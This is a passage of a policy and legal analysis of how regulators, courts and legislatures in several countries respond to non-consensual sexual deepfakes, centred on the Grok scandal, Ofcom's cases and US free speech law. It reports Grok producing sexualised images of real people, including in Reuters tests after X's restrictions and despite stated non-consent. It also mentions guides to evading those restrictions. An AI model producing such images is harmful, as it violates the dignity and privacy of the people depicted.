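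Only one of the nine suspected offences in Hendrix's translation is specifically about sexual fakes of people who did not consent. The others include complicity in possessing child abuse images, unlawful use of personal data and denying crimes against humanity. Such a broad case gives prosecutors more ways to succeed, but also makes it easier for X and the American government to portray it as an attack on a platform and its opinions. A French court could eventually convict Musk in his absence, as one did Ian Bailey, but the United States seems very unlikely to help enforce a prison sentence.

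### Lawsuits by American states

American states can sue an American company without another government's help. According to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a summary of a Wired report, Virginia and Oregon accuse SpaceX and X Corp. of deliberately using weak safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. SpaceX is a defendant because it bought xAI in February. The complaints cite safety instructions that told Grok to assume good intent and said the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily refer to a minor.

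The states also allege that tens of thousands of xAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children were incomplete, and that the center could not act in 90% of cases. If they can prove this, it will weaken xAI's suit against Minnesota, in which the company cites such reports in its favour.

### What X and xAI changed

X first allowed only paying users to request images from Grok's public account. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "totally unacceptable" that people could still make these pictures if they paid, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. She was right in principle, although the change had a practical advantage, since paying users leave payment records that police can request.

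On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. The Media Leader understood this to apply to Grok's public account and to all users worldwide (*Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use*). X also said it would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes where this was illegal.

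The worldwide restriction went further than most national laws on intimate images, which do not forbid fake bikini pictures. The geoblock was supposed to apply wherever the images were illegal, but it is hard to tell where that is. On that date neither England nor Ireland punished people who only made such images, so a company reading the law narrowly could have left the feature on in both countries.

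It is also unclear which authority prompted X's changes. By 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its case, Paris prosecutors had said they would investigate, and politicians were demanding action. X may also have worried about its advertisers. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) called the changes "a welcome development" and continued its investigation.

### Tests after the changes

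Soon after the announcement, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok produced them in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. It did so even when the reporters wrote that the person had not consented. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) also describes this finding. The drop between the two rounds could be due to chance. The reporters used the chatbot directly, not the public account that X had restricted.

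The public account seems to have improved more. Fontana and colleagues found a 3% rate of non-consensual sexualised images for February and March, far below the January figures. The January studies used a broader definition, but such a large difference suggests that the restriction reduced the abuse. The abuse still continued, and 3% of a very large number of images means many victims.

In June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American elected official, on Grok's own website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. xAI removed the links that Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Dozens is a small number, but these were only the images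 that a few journalists could find, and most private individuals have no journalists searching on their behalf.

### The statement by 61 data protection authorities

In February 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities issued a joint statement on AI-generated images. Several signatories were already investigating Grok, though the statement did not name it. The authorities said that AI image tools must comply with existing privacy law and that making non-consensual intimate images can be a crime in many countries. They expected companies to build in safeguards and to give people an accessible way to have harmful images removed quickly.

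The authorities also promised to share information with each other as far as their own laws allow. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* that the coordinators acknowledged legal limits on sharing personal data but said regulators could discuss most of their compliance work to some extent. This could save time if, for example, the Canadian regulator learns how xAI tested a safeguard and tells its British counterpart, which would then know what to ask for.

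The statement created no new powers, joint investigation or common deadline, and no signatory has to act when another asks. Nobody signed for the American government because the United States, where xAI has its headquarters, has no federal data protection regulator.

Jahangir compares Grok with Clearview AI, the facial recognition company that several regulators pursued in parallel. Some of their fines are still under appeal, and the regulators have had mixed success collecting the rest. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Jahangir that enforcement is "virtually impossible" without support from authorities in the company's own country. That is about right for most nudification websites but too pessimistic for X, which has a company in Dublin that the Irish regulator can fine, whereas Clearview claimed to have no presence in Europe.

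The statement might help a little in the Manchester case, because the tool maker is a Hong Kong company and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner is one of the five authorities that coordinated the statement. The Information Commissioner's Office could ask the Hong Kong commissioner to look into the company, and the request would not have to go through the suspended agreement on mutual legal assistance. The Hong Kong commissioner could refuse, but would not need foreign help to investigate a local firm.

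### One investigation or several?

X can reasonably object that at least four regulators in Britain and the EU are examining the same few weeks. It may have to produce the same internal documents for each of them, and a change that satisfies Ofcom may not satisfy the Commission. It could also face several fines for what it sees as a single mistake.

A single lead regulator would be simpler and give the company one set of instructions, but everyone would then depend on that regulator's speed and powers. If Ofcom had been the only regulator in charge in Britain, nobody would have been investigating how the separate Grok service makes images. Data protection regulators can examine the tool, while Ofcom and the Commission can look at how images spread on the platform. Owen Bennett, a specialist in platform regulation, told Jahangir that data protection regulators also have more mature rules and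 more experience of enforcing them.

I think it is better for regulators to share evidence but decide separately, as long as they take earlier fines into account when they set their own. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office say they are already working closely together. EU law requires data protection authorities to cooperate, but much of the cooperation between Britain and the EU depends on goodwill.

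Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification systems when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The Commission's slow progress supports her. But in the Digital Services Act case, the Commission has to review reports and procedures at length to decide whether X managed risks on its platform. The new ban applies to the system itself, which a regulator can test in an afternoon. It should therefore shorten future cases against xAI, if national authorities get the powers to enforce it.

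### What helped people already in the pictures

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok quickly, about two weeks after the images began to spread. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes* mentions both bans. Neither country had to prove a breach in court first, whereas Ofcom would have needed a court order. Such a block prevents some people from making new images but doesn't remove existing ones, which could still be seen on X because it stayed open in both countries.

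X announced its main restriction nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, so pressure and negotiation worked almost as fast as blocking, and the result applied worldwide. The restriction must have kept many women from becoming targets. But X had promised to stop producing such pictures on Grok's public account, not to find and delete those it had already posted.

The formal investigations have achieved the least so far. After nine months, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reported one concrete improvement, which was that X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. Ofcom said this was not directly related to the Grok reports. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, the category that covers intimate images, and said it hoped to publish another update before the end of the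 year. By early December it had not issued a provisional finding.

An investigation can influence a company even before the investigation ends. According to Clubic, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a document for its planned stock market listing. A fine would go to a government rather than to the women in the pictures.

Ofcom has had more success with hate and terrorist material. In May it accepted commitments from X on this content, and by October X had met the agreed targets for reviewing reports more quickly. Ofcom does not seem to have agreed similar targets for intimate images, where each day of delay gives more people time to save a copy. It could ask for them before the investigation finishes.

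In the meantime, a woman whose picture is still on X has to report it herself. The American 48-hour rule was not yet in force in January and probably does not cover most of these pictures. Data protection law may suit her better, because it applies to any picture of an identifiable person, however much clothing it shows. If she lives in Britain or the EU, she can ask X to erase the altered image, and X normally has a month to respond. X can refuse if it has a good enough reason, such as freedom of expression, and she can then complain to her national regulator or go to court. That is slow, but none of the larger cases had got her picture deleted by December.

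## The free speech conflict between the United States and other countries

The US Justice Department refused to help French prosecutors investigate X because it saw the case as an attempt to regulate an American company. Foreign authorities need American cooperation in many of the cases described so far because the largest social platforms, content delivery networks, card companies and app stores are mostly American, and so is the company that runs the register of .com addresses.

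A company with staff or money in Britain usually obeys British orders or fights them in a British court. In October 2026, for instance, Meta argued that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose such large penalties, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. A company with nothing outside the United States can wait until somebody asks an American court to enforce the order.

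### What an American court would consider

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops American governments from restricting most speech. *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (Nagrath, 2026) points out that it doesn't bind foreign governments. It becomes relevant when a foreign authority asks an American court for help, because the court is part of the American government. For this reason, a federal court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment in 1995. In the SPEECH Act of 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

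Section 230 of a 1996 communications law generally protects a website from liability for what its users post. It does not protect the creator or poster of an image, and it has exceptions, including one for federal crimes. In 2017, a California court relied on Section 230 to block American enforcement of the Canadian order against Google in *Equustek*.

American courts also traditionally refuse to collect another government's penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court asked whether the foreign law punishes a wrong against the public or compensates the injured person. An Ofcom fine looks like punishment, as does the C$100,000 that X owes to British Columbia. The rule applies whatever the fine was for, so an American court could refuse to collect an Ofcom fine against an American company for keeping a fake nude online, even if American law also required the company to remove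 the picture.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms against Ofcom

4chan is an anonymous American message board, and Kiwi Farms is an American forum known for harassment campaigns. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan by email for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users were British, its second-largest national audience. Ofcom concluded from these figures that the Online Safety Act applied to 4chan, according to extracts from the court's ruling in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

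The companies behind the two sites sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025. They asked the judge to declare Ofcom's demands unenforceable in the United States and to forbid Ofcom to enforce them there. Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* sets out their main claims:

- Ofcom's emails had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had bypassed the treaty on mutual legal assistance.
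- The demands violated the First Amendment, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- Section 230 protected the sites from liability for their users' posts.

In December 2025 Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding any of this. It argued that it belongs to a foreign state and that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a 1976 law, generally shields such bodies from American lawsuits. The sites relied on the law's exception for commercial activity. Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected that argument because private businesses do not ordinarily regulate other companies, and he dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He wrote that the sites were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

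Preston Byrne, a lawyer for 4chan, complained in *The Ofcom Files* (2025) that Ofcom treated American law as irrelevant until it needed immunity under that law. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Byrne suggests, because Ofcom can say both that British law governs a service offered in Britain and that a judge in Washington has no authority over a British regulator. An American agency sued in London would probably claim immunity too.

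Ofcom won only on the question of who could sue. Contreras expressed no view on whether it had violated anyone's rights, and said the sites could raise their objections in Britain or if Ofcom tried to collect its money in the United States. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as also saying that American courts generally decline to enforce judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal ones. These remarks are not binding, because he did not have to decide those points, but they are consistent with the older cases.

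On 20 October Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it might eventually have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, but that is an overstatement, because Dawes's remark was conditional and concerned collecting fines. Ofcom can still ask a British court to block 4chan. Byrne accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to do so, although 4chan would not help.

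Ofcom had sent 197 information notices to American addresses, and Byrne counts only four public refusals, all from his clients. He infers that the other recipients complied. Some may have quietly ignored Ofcom, and others may have complied because they have British customers.

### Bills against foreign regulation

American politicians have responded with several bills. The best known is the GRANITE Act, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced on 27 August 2026. *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* (Byrne, 2026) quotes much of its text and traces the state bills, one of which Byrne helped to write. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) lists the bill numbers of the Senate version and a rival bill. Congress Docket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* tracks an immigration bill.

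| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174 and S. 5478) | Bar American courts from enforcing foreign censorship laws; let the targets sue for a declaration | Before both houses; still a proposal on 18 November 2026 |
| HOMEFRONT Act (H.R. 10309) | Also remove foreign regulators' immunity | Introduced in the House by early September 2026 |
| No Censors on our Shores Act (H.R. 1071) | Refuse entry to, or deport, foreign officials who censor American speech | Introduced in February 2025; committee reported it to the House in April 2026 |
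| Wyoming HB 70 | Allow damages of at least $1 million against foreign regulators | Passed the state House 46–12 in February 2026; stalled in the Senate; due to return in 2027 without the right to sue |
| West Virginia's version | Similar to Wyoming's | Introduced in 2026; did not advance |
| New Hampshire's version | Bar enforcement only | Supporters planned a September 2026 filing for the 2027 session |

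The executive branch has acted too. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and four campaigners. Two of the campaigners lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse.

The GRANITE Act's ban on enforcement would mostly confirm what American courts already do, but its right to sue would be new. If the act had been law in 2025, immunity would not have ended 4chan's case, although the site could have won only a declaration, not damages. In R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), Nagrath prefers this approach to Wyoming's, which he or she thinks would encourage opportunistic lawsuits. Nagrath also has doubts about making foreign officials personally liable, because American officials would not want other countries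 to treat them that way.

The bill would do little for the largest platforms. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026) explains that most of them have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which European authorities could still fine. The bill might help their smaller rivals and some suppliers. Byrne thinks an American content delivery network or payment company could use it to resist a British order to stop serving a website, which would weaken business disruption measures.

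### Safety duties and intimate images are separate disputes

Most of this argument is about general duties on websites. None of Ofcom's fines on 4chan, for instance, was for refusing to remove an intimate image. A person can believe both that Ofcom should not regulate an American forum and that nobody should publish a fake nude of a woman in Manchester.

Congress seems to take that view of the images. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act with two votes against it in the House, according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, and by unanimous consent in the Senate. American and Dutch authorities also sometimes pursue the same material. James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, had uploaded some of his pictures to an anonymous site that Dutch authorities took offline in May 2026, according to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*.

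The amount of real conflict depends on the demand:

| Foreign demand | Similar American rule? | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a realistic nude of a private woman | Yes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Little |
| Remove a fake picture of her in underwear | Probably not in federal law | Some |
| Remove a satirical nude of a president | Perhaps on paper, but the First Amendment may protect it | Serious |
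| Reveal who posted an image | Yes, with a subpoena | Little, if the request uses an agreed route |
| Check ages on a pornography site | Yes, in Texas and many other states | Less than 4chan's lawsuit suggests |
| Assess the risks of all illegal content | No general federal duty | Serious |

Most of 4chan's fine was for failing to check users' ages, but in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks. That law covers sites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so it may not apply to a general forum. Requiring risk assessments is a more serious problem under US law. In 2024 a federal appeals court kept on hold a California rule that would have made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, because the court found that the rule probably violated the First Amendment.

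The GRANITE Act could make the two disputes harder to separate. It defines a foreign censorship law partly by whether the law would conflict with the First Amendment "if recognized in the United States". A rule confined to realistic, non-consensual nudes might not conflict. But the Online Safety Act contains many other duties, and the bill does not make clear whether a judge should consider all of them or only the part behind a particular order. If the whole Online Safety Act counted as a censorship law, an American court could not enforce even an order about a picture that American law also forbids. Congress could avoid this by exempting orders that match the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

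The American platform has a weak free speech argument for keeping the Manchester picture up, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires it to remove the image on request. If the forum belonged to an American with no foreign assets, the woman would do better to send it a removal request under the Act than to wait for Ofcom to fine it. The forum would have to qualify as a covered platform, but the Federal Trade Commission could then ask an American court to penalize it if it did not comply.

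### Could American courts strike down the TAKE IT DOWN Act?

That common ground depends on the TAKE IT DOWN Act surviving in court. Its critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, mostly accept that these images do harm but object to how Congress wrote the law. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) criticizes Congress for passing it with minimal debate despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. In *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, Greeno (2025) finds some of the Act's language ambiguous and its exceptions too narrow, and proposes changes to help it survive a challenge. Greeno also concludes that Section 230 does not prevent the government from enforcing the Act.

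FIRE, an American free speech group, compares the Act with two earlier laws that Congress passed to protect children and the Supreme Court rejected. One, which the court ruled on in 2002, banned computer-generated child pornography, including images that involved no real child. The comparison is weaker than it looks because synthetic intimate images show real people. The court noted that pictures made by altering photographs of real children affect those children's interests, and it did not rule on the part of the law that covered such pictures.

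ARI (2025), a group that supported the bill, replies that the First Amendment allows Congress to restrict child sexual abuse material, obscenity and speech integral to a crime. These categories do not cover every synthetic intimate image. A picture of an adult standing naked is not necessarily obscene, and Congress cannot remove speech from First Amendment protection just by making it a crime.

State court decisions give supporters better evidence. Between 2018 and 2022, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. All but the Illinois court applied the strictest constitutional test. All four relied partly on privacy, but a fake nude reveals no private fact. For synthetic images, the government would have to rely more on the humiliation they cause and the false impression they give.

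The requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from a real image should help with that argument. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude sexual parody of a preacher, partly because readers could not reasonably have taken it as fact. A realistic fake nude of a private person is much less like that parody than an obvious cartoon is.

If judges object to any part of the Act, it will probably be the removal duty rather than the criminal offence. The duty has no exception for matters of public concern and applies before any court has decided that the image is unlawful. Judges could strike down or limit the duty and leave the offence in place.

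Strahler's guilty plea and the warrant to seize CFAKE's domains did little to test the Act's constitutionality. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* notes that many state laws on online platforms have faced constitutional challenges, so a challenge to the Act would not be surprising.

The lawsuit over Minnesota's nudification ban shows how much drafting matters. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from nudifying others without consent, but objects that the ban counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person pictured consented. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is narrower on both points.

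### May a country regulate every service its residents can reach?

The dispute over general duties would remain even if everyone agreed about intimate images. A broad argument for the regulator's side goes like this:

1. A country may protect people on its territory from harm that comes from abroad.
2. A website that they can open can harm them, wherever its servers are.
3. The operator chooses whether to stay open to visitors from that country.
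4. The country may therefore make rules for how the website treats those visitors.

Few governments would reject the first premise, and the US government relies on it when pursuing foreign websites that harm Americans. The second premise is true of some websites but not most, so it supports rules for services that carry a real risk. The Online Safety Act partly reflects this by applying a material-risk test to sites that neither have many British users nor target them.

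The third premise is the most doubtful. A public website is accessible worldwide by default, and a hobbyist in Ohio may never have thought about British visitors, let alone chosen to serve them. This fair notice objection does not help 4chan much, because the site advertised its British audience and has received many letters from Ofcom. For a less prominent site, a warning before any penalty would largely meet the objection.

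Operators of small sites also complain that a volunteer who runs a forum can't study the laws of every country whose residents might visit. Blocking one country is easy, but if many countries made similar demands, small forums might block most of the world, and readers would lose a great deal of harmless material. The burden depends on what a law requires. Anyone who runs a forum can read an email and delete a fake nude, but a written assessment of every kind of illegal content could take days and require a lawyer.

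The reciprocity objection is that if Britain may fine an American forum, Russia may fine a British newspaper because people in Moscow can open its website. Supporters can reply that an English court would refuse to collect the Russian fine. This reply works, but by the same reasoning an American court may refuse to collect Ofcom's fine. The argument therefore supports a country's power to make a rule and to block a site at home, but gives it no claim on another country's courts.

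Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, claimed jurisdiction over any deepfake website that people can open from Manhattan, which is a broader test than Ofcom's. Americans who think Ofcom goes too far should also have doubts about Bragg's claim, even if they dislike the websites.

Ofcom says that the Online Safety Act protects people in the United Kingdom, and that services with British users or a British target market must comply wherever they are based, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. An American site can satisfy Ofcom by blocking British visitors, without changing what Americans can read.

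This is a good answer to the charge that Ofcom is trying to censor Americans, but it does not address every effect abroad. Ofcom also asked 4chan for its worldwide revenue and warned that ignoring a notice could be a crime. Large platforms often prefer one set of rules for all countries, so a foreign demand can change what Americans see. X restricted Grok's bikini pictures worldwide after pressure that came largely from abroad. R Street regards this kind of influence as a threat to American speech. But X chose how far to extend the restriction, and many of the women it protected were presumably American.

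## Suing across borders

Fines go to governments, so if the woman in Manchester wants compensation, she will probably have to sue. She can do this even if the police and regulators don't take up her case, and she only has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. But she has to identify a defendant, find a court with power over them, deliver the court papers, win, and collect the money, and the border can make each of these steps harder.

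### Naming the defendant

English courts can order a company innocently mixed up in someone's wrongdoing to identify that person. Lawyers call this a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1974 case. Since 2022, English rules have allowed claimants to seek these orders against companies abroad, but an American platform might not obey one.

The woman would do better to apply in the United States. Section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a federal court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit, even one the applicant is still preparing. The platform could then give her the creator's account details, though American law would stop it from handing over private messages. If the details led to an Irish internet provider, she would need a second order from an Irish court. EU countries have no common rule on this, so her rights depend on national law.

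A claimant can also start a case before she knows the defendant's name. English courts accept claims against "persons unknown" if the claimant can describe them clearly and can reach them somehow, such as by messaging their account. American claimants sue "John Doe" and ask for early access to evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Authorizing Expedited Discovery and Alternative Service of Process* (2025) let a company seek the identity of unknown defendants and serve them by sending a digital token to their cryptocurrency wallets. American judges usually want some evidence of a genuine claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker.

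The maker of the tool can be harder to identify than the creator of the image. David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney, told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine which website generated a given image (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

### Choosing a court

In England, a claimant normally needs the court's permission to sue someone who is abroad. She must show that she has a real case, that it fits a category in the court rules (for example, that she suffered harm in England), and that England is clearly the appropriate place for the trial. The Manchester woman could probably meet this test against the Dublin creator, because her colleagues saw the picture in Manchester.

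The EU's rules apply mainly to defendants who live in a member state. A claimant can always sue in the defendant's home country. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a victim of online harm to reputation or privacy can also sue in the country where she has her "centre of interests", usually where she lives and works, and claim there for all the harm, wherever it happened. She can also sue in any other member state where people could see the content, but only for the harm done there.

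A woman in Lyon could therefore sue the Dublin creator in France for all the damage. The Manchester woman's centre of interests is outside the EU, but she can still sue in Ireland because the creator lives there.

American courts pay more attention to what the defendant did. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that a state's courts have power over an outsider only if the defendant created a connection with the state, and that injuring someone who lives there is not enough. For claims under federal law, a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country can count if no single state has jurisdiction.

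Several appeals about foreign websites have tested this rule:

- In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused jurisdiction over the Polish operator of a pornography site, although about a fifth of its visitors were American.
- In 2024 the same court allowed a woman to sue the Czech companies behind another pornography site over videos of her abuse as a child, partly because they used American content delivery services.
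- In 2025, in *Briskin v. Shopify*, it let a Californian sue a Canadian company that had collected data from his phone, and held that the company did not have to single out California.

A forum that pays an American company to speed up its pages is therefore easier to sue in the United States than one that only has American readers. *Briskin* has not made every foreign app easy to sue, though. *Korean Search Giant, Others Escape App Data Privacy Suit* (Grande, 2026) reports that a California judge found no jurisdiction over Naver, a South Korean company accused of collecting biometric data through messaging and photo-editing apps.

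Congress may be able to widen this reach. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a terrorism statute that gave federal courts jurisdiction over two Palestinian bodies, and said the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less strictly than that of state courts. Congress could try a similar clause for intimate images, although it had an unusually strong reason to act on terrorism against Americans.

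Suing an American defendant is simpler because the claimant can do it in the defendant's home courts. On 23 January 2026 a South Carolina woman brought a class action against xAI in California after Grok turned a clothed photograph of her into a bikini picture (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). But a claimant who has an account may have agreed to sue in a particular place, unlike someone who has never used the service. When Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over Grok's pictures of her, xAI sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

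### Serving the papers

A court will not usually decide a case until the claimant has formally delivered the papers to the defendant, which lawyers call service. Most cross-border service follows the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which each country has an authority that receives and delivers foreign papers. Many places, including Ireland and Hong Kong, also accept papers by post. The Hong Kong company should have a registered office, so serving it may be easier than winning the case against it. Between themselves, EU countries use their own regulation, which also requires them to help find a defendant's address.

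The convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown. English and American courts can then allow other methods of service, such as email, but they want proof that the claimant has looked for the address. Kalish and Madara's *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant* describes a patent case in New Jersey in which the judge first refused for lack of facts, but later agreed because the claimant had made reasonable efforts to confirm an address in China. The test was whether a treaty prohibited the method, whether the method was likely to reach the defendant, and whether the claimant had tried ordinary service in good faith.

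A claimant who takes a shortcut in serving a lawsuit abroad can lose the judgment. The South Korean company behind the song "Baby Shark" emailed its lawsuit to dozens of Chinese businesses, and most of them lost by default, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi* (2025). Two appeared in court and objected to being served by email. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in New York agreed that the convention does not allow service by email in China.

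### A teenager's suit against ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the operator of ClothOff, one of the largest nudification tools. She says that in 2023 a classmate used it to turn an Instagram photograph of her at the beach into a nude. Because she was a child at the time, her lawyers can rely on federal laws about child abuse images. An adult could not use those laws but would face the same difficulties in naming the defendant and serving court papers.

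She had already sued the classmate, partly to learn what had happened and which pictures he had used. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people in such cases invoke their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, which makes it very hard to get information from anyone.

The new complaint names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, the British Virgin Islands company that Italy's data protection authority also pursued. It also names a brother and sister in Minsk, Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva, as the people who developed and run the tool. Her lawyers could name individuals largely because an investigation by *The Guardian* had already linked the siblings to it. She wants the court to have the website taken down and its content erased, according to the local broadcaster New Jersey 101.5.

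Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle because it makes them hard to serve. Nobody seems to have announced that her lawyers have served them, and there appears to be no judgment yet. If the defendants never respond, she could ask for a default judgment. She would have almost no chance of collecting damages in Minsk, but an American order against the site could still lead its American suppliers to stop doing business with it.

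San Francisco's suit shows how long suing across borders can take, even for a public office with its own lawyers. Chiu told Mantzarlis that by February 2026, eighteen months after the suit began, the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected default judgments against at least three more. It was still trying to serve another. Itai Tech, which Ofcom also fined, was among those expected to default.

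### Claims and what they pay

The next table compares what a victim could claim for.

| Claim | Does it cover synthetic images? | Whom she can sue | Possible award |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal claim, 15 U.S.C. 6851 | Disputed | Whoever disclosed the image | Actual losses or $150,000, plus legal fees |
| US DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Yes | People who knowingly make, share or solicit it, or keep it to share | Up to $250,000 |
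| British Columbia's tribunal | Yes | The person, platform or website that shared it or threatened to | Up to C$75,000 |
| Denmark's proposed likeness right | Yes, if realistic | Whoever shares it | Set under ordinary Danish rules |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Whoever decides how to use the data, including some hosts | Actual harm, including distress |
| English general law | Probably | Mainly the creator or poster | No fixed limit |

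Congress created the first of these claims in 2022 for people whose intimate images were disclosed without consent. The statute does not mention fabricated images, so a defendant can argue that a fake nude does not show the claimant's body. The SVPA, a victims' group that helped draft the DEFIANCE Act, says no federal law gives victims of deepfake pornography a right to sue.

The claimant can reasonably reply that a forgery could count under the 2022 law too, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies that law's definition of an intimate image to forgeries. She would still be taking a risk until an appeal court agrees, and the 2022 law does not cover someone who only made the image.

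The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question. It would give victims ten years to sue, but they could not use it to sue the platforms. The Senate passed the bill without opposition on 13 January 2026. It had also passed an earlier version in 2024, which died in the House. Six months after the 2026 vote, the House had still not voted, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. It cleared a Senate committee in June (S&P Global, 2026).

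Denmark's proposal has a similar aim. It would let people object when someone shares a realistic digital imitation of them, whether or not it is sexual, with an exception for satire. A woman whose photo was altered to show her in a bikini would not have to argue that the picture was intimate. But the right would apply only in Denmark.

England has no specific civil claim for intimate images. The Manchester woman would probably sue for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, and perhaps for defamation, or for harassment if the creator had targeted her repeatedly. English courts have said that information can be private even if it is false, which helps a claim over a fake image. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), the High Court awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose partner had secretly filmed her and posted the pictures on a pornography site. The award included £60,000 for the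 injury itself. Those images were real, and a judge might award less for a synthetic one, although the Manchester woman's colleagues could not tell the fake from a real image.

British Columbia offers the cheapest route. Its online Civil Resolution Tribunal can now award up to C$75,000, up from C$5,000. When the provincial government announced the increase, the tribunal had resolved 389 of 486 submissions. The old limit was too low. In *AQ v. BW*, which concerned a photograph with a message scrawled on it, the tribunal awarded the full C$5,000 even though the woman was not identifiable from the image and the posts had not stayed up long. It added C$1,000 because the other side had sent her almost 3,000 files, many of them irrelevant.

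Even a quick tribunal has to apply a definition, which will exclude some people. In *IB v. AZ* (2025), a Muslim woman brought a claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal because her former husband had filed photographs of her without her hijab in their family court case. She said this was equivalent to public nudity for her. The tribunal accepted that she sincerely believed this but dismissed the claim because the photographs did not show her nude or nearly nude.

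### Russmedia and the fake advertisement

In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, publi24.ro, saying that a woman was offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a higher court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

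The judges ruled in December 2025 that a marketplace shares responsibility for the personal data in its users' advertisements. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), it has to do the following:

1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, before it publishes them.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person shown.
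3. If not, refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies.
4. Take security measures to discourage other sites from copying it.

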